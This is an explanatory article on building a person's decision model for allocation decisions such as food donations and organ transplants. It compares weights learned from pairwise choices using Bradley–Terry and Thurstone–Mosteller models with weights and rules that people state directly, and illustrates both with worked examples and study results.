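# Pairwise Comparisons and Explicit Rules as Ways to Build a Stakeholder's Decision Model

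## What is a decision model of one person, and what is it for?

A decision model of one person is a formula or set of rules that takes in facts about several options and returns a score for each, a ranking, or a choice. It is meant to reflect what that person thinks should be done. The options, or alternatives, might be patients waiting for a kidney, charities that could use a delivery of food, or draft replies from a chatbot. The facts about them are called features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list or the length of the drive to a charity. The most common kind, a linear model, multiplies each feature by a weight that sets how much the feature raises or lowers an alternative's score, then adds up the results. The alternative with the highest total ranks first.

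People build such models because automated systems now make, or help make, decisions that the people affected disagree about, and nobody can bring those people together for every decision. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes one answer, called virtual democracy, in which a system learns each stakeholder's preferences, predicts how that stakeholder would judge the alternatives when a decision arises, and combines the predictions. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops to charities. Each person's model ranks all the possible recipients of a donation, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. A recipient in place k out of m earns m − k points from each ranking, and the point totals determine the final order. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea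 to chatbots, using a "jury" of personalised models to rank candidate replies.

Other systems average everyone's weights into one fixed formula instead of using ballots. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that if 60% of people hold one set of weights and 40% hold its exact opposite, the average ranks every pair of options as the majority does, so the 40% lose every comparison. In the paper's three real datasets, however, people's weights were similar enough that averaging gave everyone a fair share of agreement. Under either scheme, a person answers some questions, and the model's output then counts as that person's view. A fault in the model therefore repeats in every later decision, when the person is not there to correct it.

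### Learning the model, or asking for it

There are two main ways to obtain the model. One is to use pairwise comparisons, in which the person sees two alternatives and says which should be chosen. A program then searches for the weights that best reproduce the answers, and the result is called a learned model. This method comes from the psychology of paired comparison. Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, worked out how to place items on a common scale from judgements about two at a time.

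The other way is to ask the person directly for the weights or rules, such as "poverty counts twice as much as distance" or "never send a volunteer more than 40 minutes". This produces a stated model. The approach comes from decision analysis, where an analyst splits a choice into objectives and asks the decision maker how to trade them off, and from expert systems, which are programs written from the rules that specialists say they follow.

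In a pairwise comparison, the person only has to judge a concrete case, and the program infers the reasons behind the judgment. Writing explicit rules gives the person full control, including over exceptions, but assumes that people know the weight they give each factor well enough to write it down.

### One donation, two possible recipients

Suppose a food donation can go to recipient A, a charity 15 minutes away in an area with a 12% poverty rate, or to recipient B, 45 minutes away in an area with a 48% rate. In this example, both features (travel time and poverty rate) range from 0 to 60, much as they do in the data Lee and colleagues used, so dividing by 60 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

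| | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Poverty rate | 12% | 48% |
| Travel time, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Poverty rate, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The rescaling makes the weights comparable. Each weight measures how much the score changes when its feature moves from the bottom of its range to the top, regardless of the feature's original units.

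Take a person for whom poverty speaks in favour of a recipient and travel time against, so that

score = (poverty weight × poverty rate) − (travel weight × travel time).

With a poverty weight of 0.6 and a travel weight of 0.4, recipient A scores 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 and recipient B scores 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18, so the donation goes to B. If the two weights are swapped, A scores −0.07 and B scores −0.13, so the donation goes to A. Doubling both weights would not change who receives the donation in either case, because only their ratio affects the ranking. B is 0.60 ahead on poverty and 0.50 behind on travel, so B wins whenever the poverty weight is more than about 0.83 times the travel weight.

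Someone who picks B tells the program only that their ratio is above the threshold of 0.83, so it could be 0.9 or 9. The program needs further comparisons, with other distances and poverty rates, to narrow it down. If the person states the ratio instead, no comparisons are needed, provided that the number is right and that they actually weigh the two features this way.

### Five standards for judging a model

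Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's answers that a model predicts correctly, counting only answers not used to build it. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned a linear model for each of 26 members of academic communities, then gave each person ten new, randomly drawn comparisons. The models predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding replies of "too close to call". Random guessing between two options would get about half right. Ten questions per person is a small test, so any one participant's score is much less informative than the average. Even if all 26 models were equally good, chance alone would give their individual scores a standard deviation of about 13 or 14 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 16.3.

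Endorsement is the person's own judgement, after inspecting the model, that it represents their view. Endorsement requires a model that people can read, or at least a display of its weights and some sample decisions.

Response stability is how often a person gives their more common answer when the same comparison is repeated. For a question with two possible answers, it lies between 50% and 100%. Most surveys cannot measure it because they include each question only once, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) argues that expressing a preference on one occasion does not show that a person would express it on another. Stability is a property of the respondent and the question, and it limits how accurate any model can be. If someone picks B eight times in ten, a model that always gives the same answer to that question will be right at most 80% of the time over many repetitions.

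Expressiveness is the range of views a type of model can represent. A linear model cannot represent the view that poverty matters only once it passes 30%, but a list of rules can.

Effort includes the number of questions, the time they take and the thought they require. Zilberstein and colleagues needed an average of about 40 comparisons per person, with a range of 17 to 74, and the people who gave up stopped after about eight. In the Moral Machine, an online survey about how self-driving cars should behave in crashes, each respondent answered only 13 comparisons, but *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that models of single respondents built on so few answers have low accuracy.

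### Why the standards can disagree

A model can predict a person's answers and still misrepresent their reasons. Someone might hold that any charity in an area with more than 30% poverty comes before any charity below that line, however long the drive. Between A and B, this person and the linear model with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both pick B. But between a charity 50 minutes away with 32% poverty and one 10 minutes away with 28%, the person picks the distant one, while the model picks the near one, with scores of about −0.01 for the distant charity and 0.21 for the near one. If pairs like this are rare among the test questions, the model's held-out accuracy will be high, yet the person may reject it as soon as they see it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) use interviews about kidney allocation to distinguish matching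 a person's verdict from reaching it in the same way, and they consider that the second may matter more.

Conversely, people may endorse a tidy set of weights that their own choices do not follow. The model's purpose determines whether this mismatch counts against the weights or the choices. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) sets out the old division in decision theory between descriptive theories of how people behave and prescriptive theories of how they should. If the aim is to forecast someone's choices, accuracy on held-out choices is the natural test. A model that votes on its owner's behalf has a prescriptive purpose, so the person's past choices are evidence of their view, alongside what they say on reflection.

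Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the model may be wrong or the person's answers may be inconsistent. The 75.8% accuracy that Zilberstein and colleagues found does not separate the two, because they asked new questions instead of repeating old ones. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when they counted as correct every pair on which the model's scores contradicted the person's answer by no more than 0.1. Most misses were therefore near ties, where one would expect errors from either an inconsistent respondent or slightly wrong weights.

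More expressive models take more effort to build. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the only assumption about people's scores is that more of a good thing never lowers them, finding the best alternative for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of features. If the scores are linear, the number of questions can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features. The exponential growth is a worst-case result, but it helps explain why linear models dominate the field even though they are less expressive.

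A more flexible predictor isn't necessarily more accurate, either. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, the same researchers gave large language models both the answers and the explanations. The best of these predictors got 79.2% of the fresh questions right, and the linear models got 82.3%. With ten fresh questions per participant, the difference is four answers out of 130, too few to show that the linear models were better. But the result gives some reason to doubt that the explanations could have added much to what the linear models captured.

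### Own choice, case judgement and recommended policy

All five standards assume that the questions asked for the right thing. A volunteer driver choosing between the two deliveries in the example can give different answers without contradicting herself. She says A when asked which one she would take, because she has an hour free and A is close. She says B when asked which charity should get this donation, because the need there is greater. When asked what the service should do with donations in general, she says that the poorer area should come first but that no volunteer should drive more than 40 minutes, and under that policy this donation goes to A. These answers are her own choice, her judgement of the case and the policy she would recommend. She could give any of the three to a survey that asks only "A or B?"

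Designers of allocation systems usually want to know something other than what a person would choose for themselves. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) defines moral preferences as a person's views on the right thing to do when the action could seriously harm others, whether or not it could also harm the person answering. In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording matters by running two nearly identical surveys of the British public. In one, 1,020 people chose between life situations for themselves. In the other, 3,009 people chose which situation policy makers should try to bring about for a group of others. The two sets of answers differed significantly on housing and employment, but not on physical health, mental health, loneliness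 or neighbourhood safety. People preferred not working, as in retirement, to caring for a sick relative when choosing for themselves, but preferred the reverse for society.

A question's wording alone may not determine whose point of view people answer from. Before the main survey, the researchers interviewed six people as they worked through a draft of the social version. They could not tell whether some were answering for society or from their own circumstances, so they added reminders. Even so, 15% of respondents to the final social survey said they were unsure of their answers, compared with 9% in the personal survey.

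The step from case judgement to policy is easier to overlook, because both concern what should be done. The Moral Machine asks how a car ought to behave in one scenario, and *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some people want manufacturers to program cars according to the pooled answers. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, replies that the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle behind such scenarios, misstates the question that self-driving cars raise. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal reason why case judgements and policy can differ. A policy is a decision rule, a function that assigns an output to every possible input, and some wishes concern the whole function. Someone who wants every neighbourhood to receive a fair share of the food cannot say whether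 B should have this donation without knowing where the other donations go.

Judgements about one case and about many cases do not always differ in practice. Redelmeier and Tversky reported in 1990 that physicians and students often decided differently about one patient than about a group of similar patients, but later researchers failed to reproduce the gap. DeKay, Hershey and colleagues (2006), in *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?*, had 168 doctors, medical students and undergraduates rank nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. No vaccine had an average rank of 8.39 for the single patient and 8.18 for the thousand, a difference well within chance. The undergraduates had expected the larger number to make vaccination look better, but their own rankings did not show this. However, one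 patient's flu shot takes nothing away from the next patient, so a judgement about one can be repeated for all. A judgement about one food donation is a weaker guide to policy, because food that goes to B cannot also go to A.

Zilberstein and colleagues avoid the step by asking about policy results from the start. Their participants compared two versions of the whole heart transplant system rather than two patients. In one comparison, for instance, one version offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and a higher survival rate on the waiting list, while the other gave more transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. The researchers argue that asking about patients confuses the means with the ends. But their participants did not judge pairs of patients as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights would have differed between the two kinds of question.

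## How is a model learned from choices between pairs?

Whether a question concerns one delivery or a whole policy, the program that learns from the answers receives two lists of numbers and a note of which one the person chose. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed asking each voter to compare a few dozen pairs, learning a model of each voter from the answers, merging the models into a single summary, and using the summary to decide new cases. They tried this on 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website.

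To learn one person's model, the designer chooses the features, generates pairs of alternatives, collects the person's choices, fits weights to most of those choices, and tests the weights on the rest. In the food donation project, Lee and colleagues gave each participant a one-hour session. A web application randomly generated 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and the participant chose one from each pair while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted their models to 86% of the data and tested them on the other 14%.

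### From scores to probabilities

The usual starting point is the linear score, which in mathematical notation is

u(x) = β·x

Here x is the list of an alternative's feature values, β (beta) is the list of the person's weights, and the dot stands for the same weighted sum as before. Suppose the travel weight is −2 and the poverty weight is 3. These have the same ratio as the 0.4 and 0.6 in the earlier example, except that the travel weight now includes the minus sign. Recipient A (15 minutes away, 12% poverty) scores (−2 × 0.25) + (3 × 0.20) = 0.1. Recipient B (45 minutes away, 48% poverty) scores (−2 × 0.75) + (3 × 0.80) = 0.9.

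On these scores alone, the person would pick B every time. Real respondents are less consistent, so researchers use a random utility model. Each time the person faces the question, the model adds a random amount to each alternative's score, and the person picks the alternative with the higher total. The random amounts, or noise, represent lapses of attention, passing moods and anything else that affects an answer but isn't one of the features. Economists call the score "utility". Lee and colleagues use the word to mean how much the respondent thinks an outcome benefits society, not what the respondent gains.

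How often B wins depends on the shape of the noise. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, named after Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, assumes a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

P(B over A) = Φ((u(B) − u(A)) / s)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random amounts, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the noise on each alternative has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2, so s is √2. B leads by 0.8, so the probability of choosing B is Φ(0.8 / 1.41) = 0.71.

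The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function instead:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(B) − u(A))))

A lead of 0.8 gives 1 / (1 + 0.45) = 0.69. This formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The version for ranking more than two alternatives is called Plackett–Luce.

The two models give nearly the same probabilities when the alternatives are close, but differ more on the chance of an upset when they are far apart. If B led by 5 instead of 0.8, A would have a 0.7% chance of being chosen under Bradley–Terry, but only about 0.3% under Thurstone–Mosteller with noise of the same variance. One careless answer to a lopsided pair therefore shifts the Thurstone–Mosteller weights more.

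Both models assume that only the gap between the scores matters. This is a substantial assumption because it ties together a person's answers to different pairs. Suppose B beats A with probability 0.69, and a third charity, C, beats B with the same probability. Under Bradley–Terry, C's score must then be 1.6 higher than A's, so C beats A with probability 0.83. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, derive this kind of model from three conditions. The order in which the alternatives appear must not matter, the probabilities for A against B and B against C must determine the one for A against C, and every probability between 0 and 1 must occur for some pair. They acknowledge that people sometimes break the first two conditions. They also show that, with linear scores, the Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic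 regression and the Thurstone–Mosteller model to probit regression. Standard statistical software can fit both.

Researchers still use both models. Baharav and colleagues used a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to learn each voter's weights in all five of their datasets, which include crash dilemmas and kidney allocation. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model with 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers instead of each person's. This pooling makes disagreement among a country's residents look like noise in one person's choices.

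### Finding the weights

Fitting starts from a guess at the weights. Given that guess, the model assigns a probability to each answer the person gave, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood of the guess. Suppose the person in the example picks A. Under Bradley–Terry, weights of −2 and 3 gave that answer a probability of 0.31. Weights of −3 and 2, which put travel first, give it 0.57. The second guess has almost twice the likelihood of the first, based on this one answer. The maximum likelihood method looks for the weights with the highest likelihood based on all the answers.

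The product of 50 probabilities is a tiny number, so programs add up logarithms instead, which leaves the best weights unchanged. Let d be the feature values of the chosen alternative minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is then

ℓ(β) = Σ log(1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)))

with one term for each answer. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, is

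Σ (1 − p) d

where p is the probability that the current weights gave to the answer the person chose. If the weights already made an answer nearly certain, 1 − p is close to zero and the answer contributes almost nothing. A surprising answer contributes nearly the whole of d.

The program moves the weights a small step in this direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This method is called gradient descent because programs usually minimize the loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood. Lee and colleagues fitted their participants' weights this way.

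Here is one such step, after the person picks A:

| | Travel time | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | −2 | 3 |
| A minus B (d) | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Gradient, 0.69 × d | −0.345 | −0.414 |
| Step at a learning rate of 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Weight after | −2.03 | 2.96 |

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Because the person chose the nearer recipient in the less poor area, travel now counts slightly more against a recipient and poverty slightly less in the recipient's favour. The probability of B drops from 0.69 to 0.68. If the person had picked B, as the model predicted, the step would have been less than half as long, moving the weights to −1.98 and 3.02. The Thurstone–Mosteller model with unit variances moves the weights to −2.04 and 2.95 after a choice of A, so the choice of noise distribution makes little difference here.

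We cannot tell from one answer whether the person minds driving more than the model assumed or cares about poverty less. The step therefore changes both weights, in proportion to how much the two recipients differ on each feature. Distinguishing the two explanations requires answers about pairs that differ by other amounts on these features. The program goes through the answers repeatedly until the steps become negligible. In both models, the log-likelihood has no local maximum lower than the global one, so a poor first guess slows the fitting but does not lead to the wrong weights.

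If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, scaling those weights up always makes the answers more probable, so maximizing the likelihood makes the weights grow without limit. This can easily happen when someone has answered a few dozen questions consistently. Programs handle it by stopping early or by adding a penalty for large weights.

### Why the weights have no natural size

The weights grow in that case because, once the amount of noise is fixed, their overall size measures how consistent the person is. Under Bradley–Terry, three sets of weights with the same ratio always rank A and B the same way but predict very different behaviour:

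| Travel weight | Poverty weight | B's lead | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| −20 | 30 | 8 | above 0.999 |

Doubling both the weights and the amount of noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the answers cannot determine the two separately. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, explains that a logistic model therefore fixes the variance of the noise on each alternative at π²/6, or about 1.6. This makes its weights about 1.3 times as large as those of a model with a variance of 1. Noothigattu and colleagues instead use a variance of one half for each alternative in their Thurstone–Mosteller model. With that variance, weights of −2 and 3 imply a probability of 0.79 for B rather than 0.71. Two studies can thus report different weights for people who behave identically, although the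 ratio between the weights is the same under either convention.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare people. Small weights may come from someone who cares little about the features or from someone who cares a lot but answered carelessly. Lee and colleagues rescaled each participant's weights before averaging them within a stakeholder group. Without rescaling, the most consistent respondents would have had the most influence on the average.

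The probability that people choose one option over another does not measure how much more they value it. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a parallel kidney study by other researchers, which used weights derived from choice probabilities to measure how much society gains from a transplant. They write that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much.

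Adding the same amount to every alternative's score also leaves the choices unchanged, so a feature with the same value for both alternatives cancels out. Lee and colleagues had to work around this for donation type, which is the same whichever charity receives the donation. For participants who considered donation type, they trained one model on common donations such as bread and produce, and another on less common ones such as meat and dairy. Accuracy improved overall, even though each model had only roughly half the answers to learn from.

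Once the weights are learned, the noise is usually ignored. In one experiment, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* has each country's model choose the higher-scoring outcome, however small the lead. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a result that supports this shortcut. If the random rankings generated by a Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model are treated as ballots, the alternative with the highest underlying score will be among the winners under any voting rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike, and never penalises an alternative for moving up a ballot. The drawback of the shortcut is that a near tie and an obvious case produce the same output.

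### Why simple models predicted better

Lee and colleagues tried several alternatives to the linear score but describe the results without accuracy figures. Some participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, a pattern that a single weight on size cannot reproduce, so the researchers added the square of each feature. The resulting curves matched participants' views more closely, but accuracy on held-out answers fell slightly. When they added products and powers of features up to the fourth degree, accuracy fell with each degree.

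They also tested methods that classify the difference between two recipients instead of giving each one a noisy score. These were a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, a one-layer neural network, and a ranking support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates chosen from rejected alternatives by the widest margin. Overall, the linear random utility models strongly outperformed these methods, and Thurstone–Mosteller did better than Plackett–Luce.

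Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of the more complex scores to the small amount of data. There were seven features, not counting donation type, so a linear score needs seven weights. Adding squares makes 14, and including all products and powers raises the number to 35 at the second degree, 119 at the third and 329 at the fourth. The training data was 86% of 40 to 50 answers, or about 34 to 43. When there are more weights than answers, many different sets of weights can fit the answers perfectly but predict different choices for the next pair. The decision tree also overfitted the training answers, so the researchers had to limit its depth and prune it.

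Some of these comparisons do not test whether a linear score is the right one. A basic support vector machine also uses a linear score, and the researchers describe the neural network as essentially a linear Plackett–Luce model. Yet the network slightly outperformed the Plackett–Luce model itself. If two nearly identical methods can perform differently, the small gaps between the other methods mean little. The test sets were also tiny, since 14% of one session's answers is only six or seven per person.

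Cousins and colleagues found a similar ranking in a larger comparison. They fitted separate models to the kidney choices of 55 people from two studies, held out 30% of the answers for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | 90% | 89% |
| Support vector machine | 89% | 89% |
| Multi-layer neural network | 89% | 86% |
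| Random forest (many trees combined) | 86% | 85% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The answers came from the experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which people judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions, so scarce data is unlikely to be the only reason that trees do badly. A tree has to approximate a gradual trade-off in steps, using yes-or-no splits, and each split leaves fewer answers for learning the next one. The neural network, which can represent curves and exceptions, came within one point of the logistic classifier in the first study and within three points in the second.

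However, a good linear fit does not show that people decide by adding up weighted features. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision makers who followed rules of thumb such as cut-offs and point counts. The logistic classifier still predicted 85% of their choices on average, against 89% for the researchers' own models, which can represent such rules. One simulated decision maker gave one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependents, and one to any patient who had waited more than six years. It then added random noise to the difference in points. The logistic classifier predicted 74% of its choices correctly, and the researchers' model predicted 76%. A weighted sum can come this close because a patient who has waited longer is more likely to have passed six years, so the two methods usually favour the same person.

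### What the designer has already decided

The designer settles much of what the answers can reveal before asking the first question, starting with the features. Lee and colleagues took theirs from earlier interviews with the food service's stakeholders, keeping those that came up most often and had reliable data. They left out the type and address of each organisation because these might suggest the race, gender or age of its clients and prompt biased answers. The participants' community thus shaped the list, but no individual could add to it. Keswani and colleagues came closer to a personal list in their kidney interviews by first asking each participant which features should and should not count. They then built the opening comparison from two features the participant considered relevant, with one favouring each patient and everything else equal. This is practical in an interview with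 three comparisons, but an allocation system would need records of every feature anyone might name.

The range of each feature also matters. In the first experiment of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the patients had consumed zero, two or four alcoholic drinks a day, so the answers cannot show how anyone would judge a patient who had ten. The range also affects the size of a weight. In the running example, 60% poverty is the top of the scale and the poverty weight is 3. If the designer had put the top at 100%, the same view would have produced a weight of 5. Lee and colleagues put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranked the features' importance for each participant by the size of the weights, so the ranking partly depends on where each scale ends.

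The choice of pairs determines which trade-offs the person faces. In that first kidney experiment, 52 of the 60 pairs in a session had randomly chosen values. Each of the four features had three possible values. If every value was equally likely and everyone agrees which end of each scale is better, about 38% of such pairs involved no trade-off, because one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature. Answers to these pairs can confirm that a feature counts for or against a patient, but they reveal little about how much it counts relative to the others. Lee and colleagues removed improbable combinations, such as a very high income with a very high poverty rate. The remaining cases were more realistic, but high poverty now tended to come with low income, which makes it harder to tell which of the two a participant was responding to.

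Finally, the designer chooses the type of model. A linear score cannot represent a cut-off or an exception, however many answers it is fitted to. Testing on held-out answers can reveal a poor choice of model, as it did with Lee and colleagues' decision tree. It is much less likely to reveal a missing feature or too narrow a range, because the test pairs come from the same generator as the pairs used for fitting. If the pairs never mention whether a charity has a freezer, the model can correctly predict every answer from someone who cares about this and still send frozen meat to a charity that cannot store it.

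## How do people state weights and rules directly?

Someone who cares whether a charity has a freezer can write the rule "no frozen meat for a charity without a freezer" instead of waiting for a program to infer it. The rule then applies from the next delivery on. Several procedures let people write down views like this, and they require different things of the person.

### Five procedures

A scoring sheet divides each feature into bands and gives points for each band:

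| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | under 20%: 0 points | 20–40%: 3 points | over 40%: 6 points |
| Travel time | under 20 minutes: 4 points | 20–40 minutes: 2 points | over 40 minutes: 0 points |

Recipient A from the earlier example (15 minutes away, 12% poverty) gets 4 points, and recipient B (45 minutes away, 48% poverty) gets 6, so the donation goes to B. Anyone can apply the sheet by hand, but the score jumps between bands. An increase in poverty from 39% to 41% adds three points, while an increase from 21% to 39% adds none.

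In point allocation, the person divides 100 points among the features. Someone who gives 60 to poverty and 40 to travel gets the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 used earlier, and B wins again. Any points for a third feature would have to come from these two.

Swing weighting starts from an imaginary charity with the weakest claim on every feature, such as one 60 minutes away in an area with no poverty. The person says which feature matters most to change to its other extreme. If they would rather raise poverty from 0% to 60% than cut the drive from 60 minutes to zero, the poverty change gets 100 points. They then rate the drive change relative to it, for example at 67 points. Dividing each rating by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 again, but this time the person has rated two specific changes instead of two words.

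If-then rules can set limits that no other feature can outweigh. Suppose the rules are "never drive more than 40 minutes; among the remaining charities, put those above 30% poverty first; break ties by choosing the nearest". B is too far away, so the donation goes to A. The person has to order the rules and add a default for cases they don't cover.

An ordered list ranks the features, and the first decisive one settles the case. One such list might favor the poorer area if the poverty rates differ by at least 10 percentage points, and otherwise the one with the shorter travel time. B's poverty rate is 36 points higher, so B wins regardless of travel time. A list like this can produce circular preferences. For example, three charities might have poverty rates of 10%, 18% and 26% and be 10, 20 and 30 minutes away. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because each poverty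 gap is only 8 points and the nearer charity wins. But the third beats the first, because that gap is 16 points. Sorting poverty rates into fixed bands, as the scoring sheet does, prevents this.

### Why a weight needs a range

People can say that poverty is "very" important, but that doesn't determine a numerical weight, which also depends on the feature's range. Suppose poverty has a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −2, with ranges of 0–60% and 0–60 minutes each rescaled to 0–1. Ten percentage points of poverty then add 0.5 to a charity's score, as much as 15 minutes less driving. Now suppose the service works only in areas with poverty rates between 0% and 30%, and the designer rescales that narrower range to 0–1. With the same weight of 3, ten percentage points add 1.0, as much as 30 minutes less driving. The model now counts poverty twice as heavily, even though the person has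 not changed their mind. To keep the same trade-off, the weight must fall to 1.5.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the general rule for linear scores, which is to multiply the old weight by the new range and divide by the old one. Someone who divided 100 points between poverty and travel would have to cut poverty from 60 points to about 43. Failing to adjust the weights can change which charity gets the food. Suppose one charity is 15 minutes away with 10% poverty and another is 45 minutes away with 22%. Under the original weights and scale, the nearer one scores higher, because the difference in travel counts for 1.0 and the difference in poverty for 0.6. Keeping the poverty weight at 3 on the narrower scale raises the poverty difference to 1.2, so the more distant charity scores higher.

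People who state their weights have to make this correction in their heads, while a program that learns from choices makes it automatically, as long as the person still chooses the same way between the same charities.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges to see whether people adjust their weights to match. They tested both a regression procedure, which estimates weights statistically, and direct judgements of the ratio between weights. People adjusted less than the theory requires with both methods, but came closer with the regression procedure. The researchers' index of adjustment is 1 if people adjust their weights fully and 0 if they do not adjust them at all. According to Monat, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

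Swing weighting addresses the problem by including the range in the question. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, added it to SMART, an older scoring method that had used plain importance ratings. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared methods in two experiments. The index was 0.12 for plain importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for a method in which people state how much of one feature they would give up for another. Fischer's explanation is that the more a task makes people compare gains on one feature with gains on another, the more attention they pay to ranges.

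Weights with an index of 0.62 can still lead to the wrong choice. In an example from Monat, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. A Cavalier and an Accord both cost about $16,000, but the Cavalier is $200 cheaper and worse on everything else. Stretching the small price range over a scale from 0 to 10 gives the Cavalier a score of 7.0 and the Accord 3.0. The Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8 with fully adjusted weights, but the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9 with weights at an index of 0.62. Monat constructed the case to show the error, giving the heaviest weight to the feature with the least real variation, and accepts that weak adjustment often makes no difference to the decision.

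People who do not adjust their weights to the range of the options may have good reason. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the options change arbitrarily. Beattie and Baron's experiments, which Monat reviews, fit this explanation. In five of the six, participants' weights did not respond to the range. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

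Monat therefore proposes fixing each scale once, using the best and worst values in the person's own experience, and then asking directly about importance. This would suit a food service whose deliveries vary from week to week, because the weights would not need weekly revision. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights stated for other ranges, which counts against the idea that people have one natural scale on which their stated weights are right.

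### How 20 people described their own decisions

Keswani, Conitzer and their co-authors interviewed 20 members of the US public online about kidney allocation between January and July 2024. They asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The participant then judged three pairs of patients while thinking aloud, first a tailored pair and then two that everyone saw. The shared pairs described patients by the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers chose these two pairs because people in an earlier experiment had often changed their answers to them. The interviewees disagreed with each other about both pairs, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in the second pair and 12 choosing patient A in the third.

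Ten participants used thresholds or treated a feature as nonlinear in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them reasoned that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four participants, including this one, counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewer had briefed everyone that patients live for five to ten years on dialysis on average, so these participants probably took their cut-off from the briefing. A stated rule can therefore depend on what the designer tells people, much as a learned model depends on which pairs the designer shows them.

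Other participants described something close to an ordered list. One put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the two patients were close on years. Eight decided a hard case by a single feature, though they didn't all use the same one. In the third pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant decided by the years gained. Another felt the advantages cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer.

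Four participants counted points. In the second pair, one of them gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and gave patient B two, for working hours and waiting time. The same person then said that dependents and years of life mattered more, so the count was a weighted sum without numerical weights. Another participant tried to count points but got stuck when both patients had the same number.

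The interviewer then showed five descriptions of how people decide and asked how well each one fitted:

- going with your gut
- choosing the option you would regret least
- choosing the option that gives you most satisfaction or pride
- stringing together if-then statements with cut-offs
- giving each feature a priority weight and adding or comparing the weights

Most participants said the weights fitted best, followed by the if-then statements. But when the interviewer asked about the weights, they could say only which features weighed more. One said that the chance of a successful transplant came well ahead of the rest and that dependents got a lower weight. Such answers give a designer the order of the weights, but no ratios between them and no ranges for the features.

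Many participants also confused the strategy they had just used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The interviewers contributed to this by asking people to decide as individuals while remembering that they were recommending rules for future patients. A designer who asks for "your rules" without specifying which kind can expect the same confusion. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the five descriptions were not very useful and that they learned more from the reasons people gave while judging the pairs.

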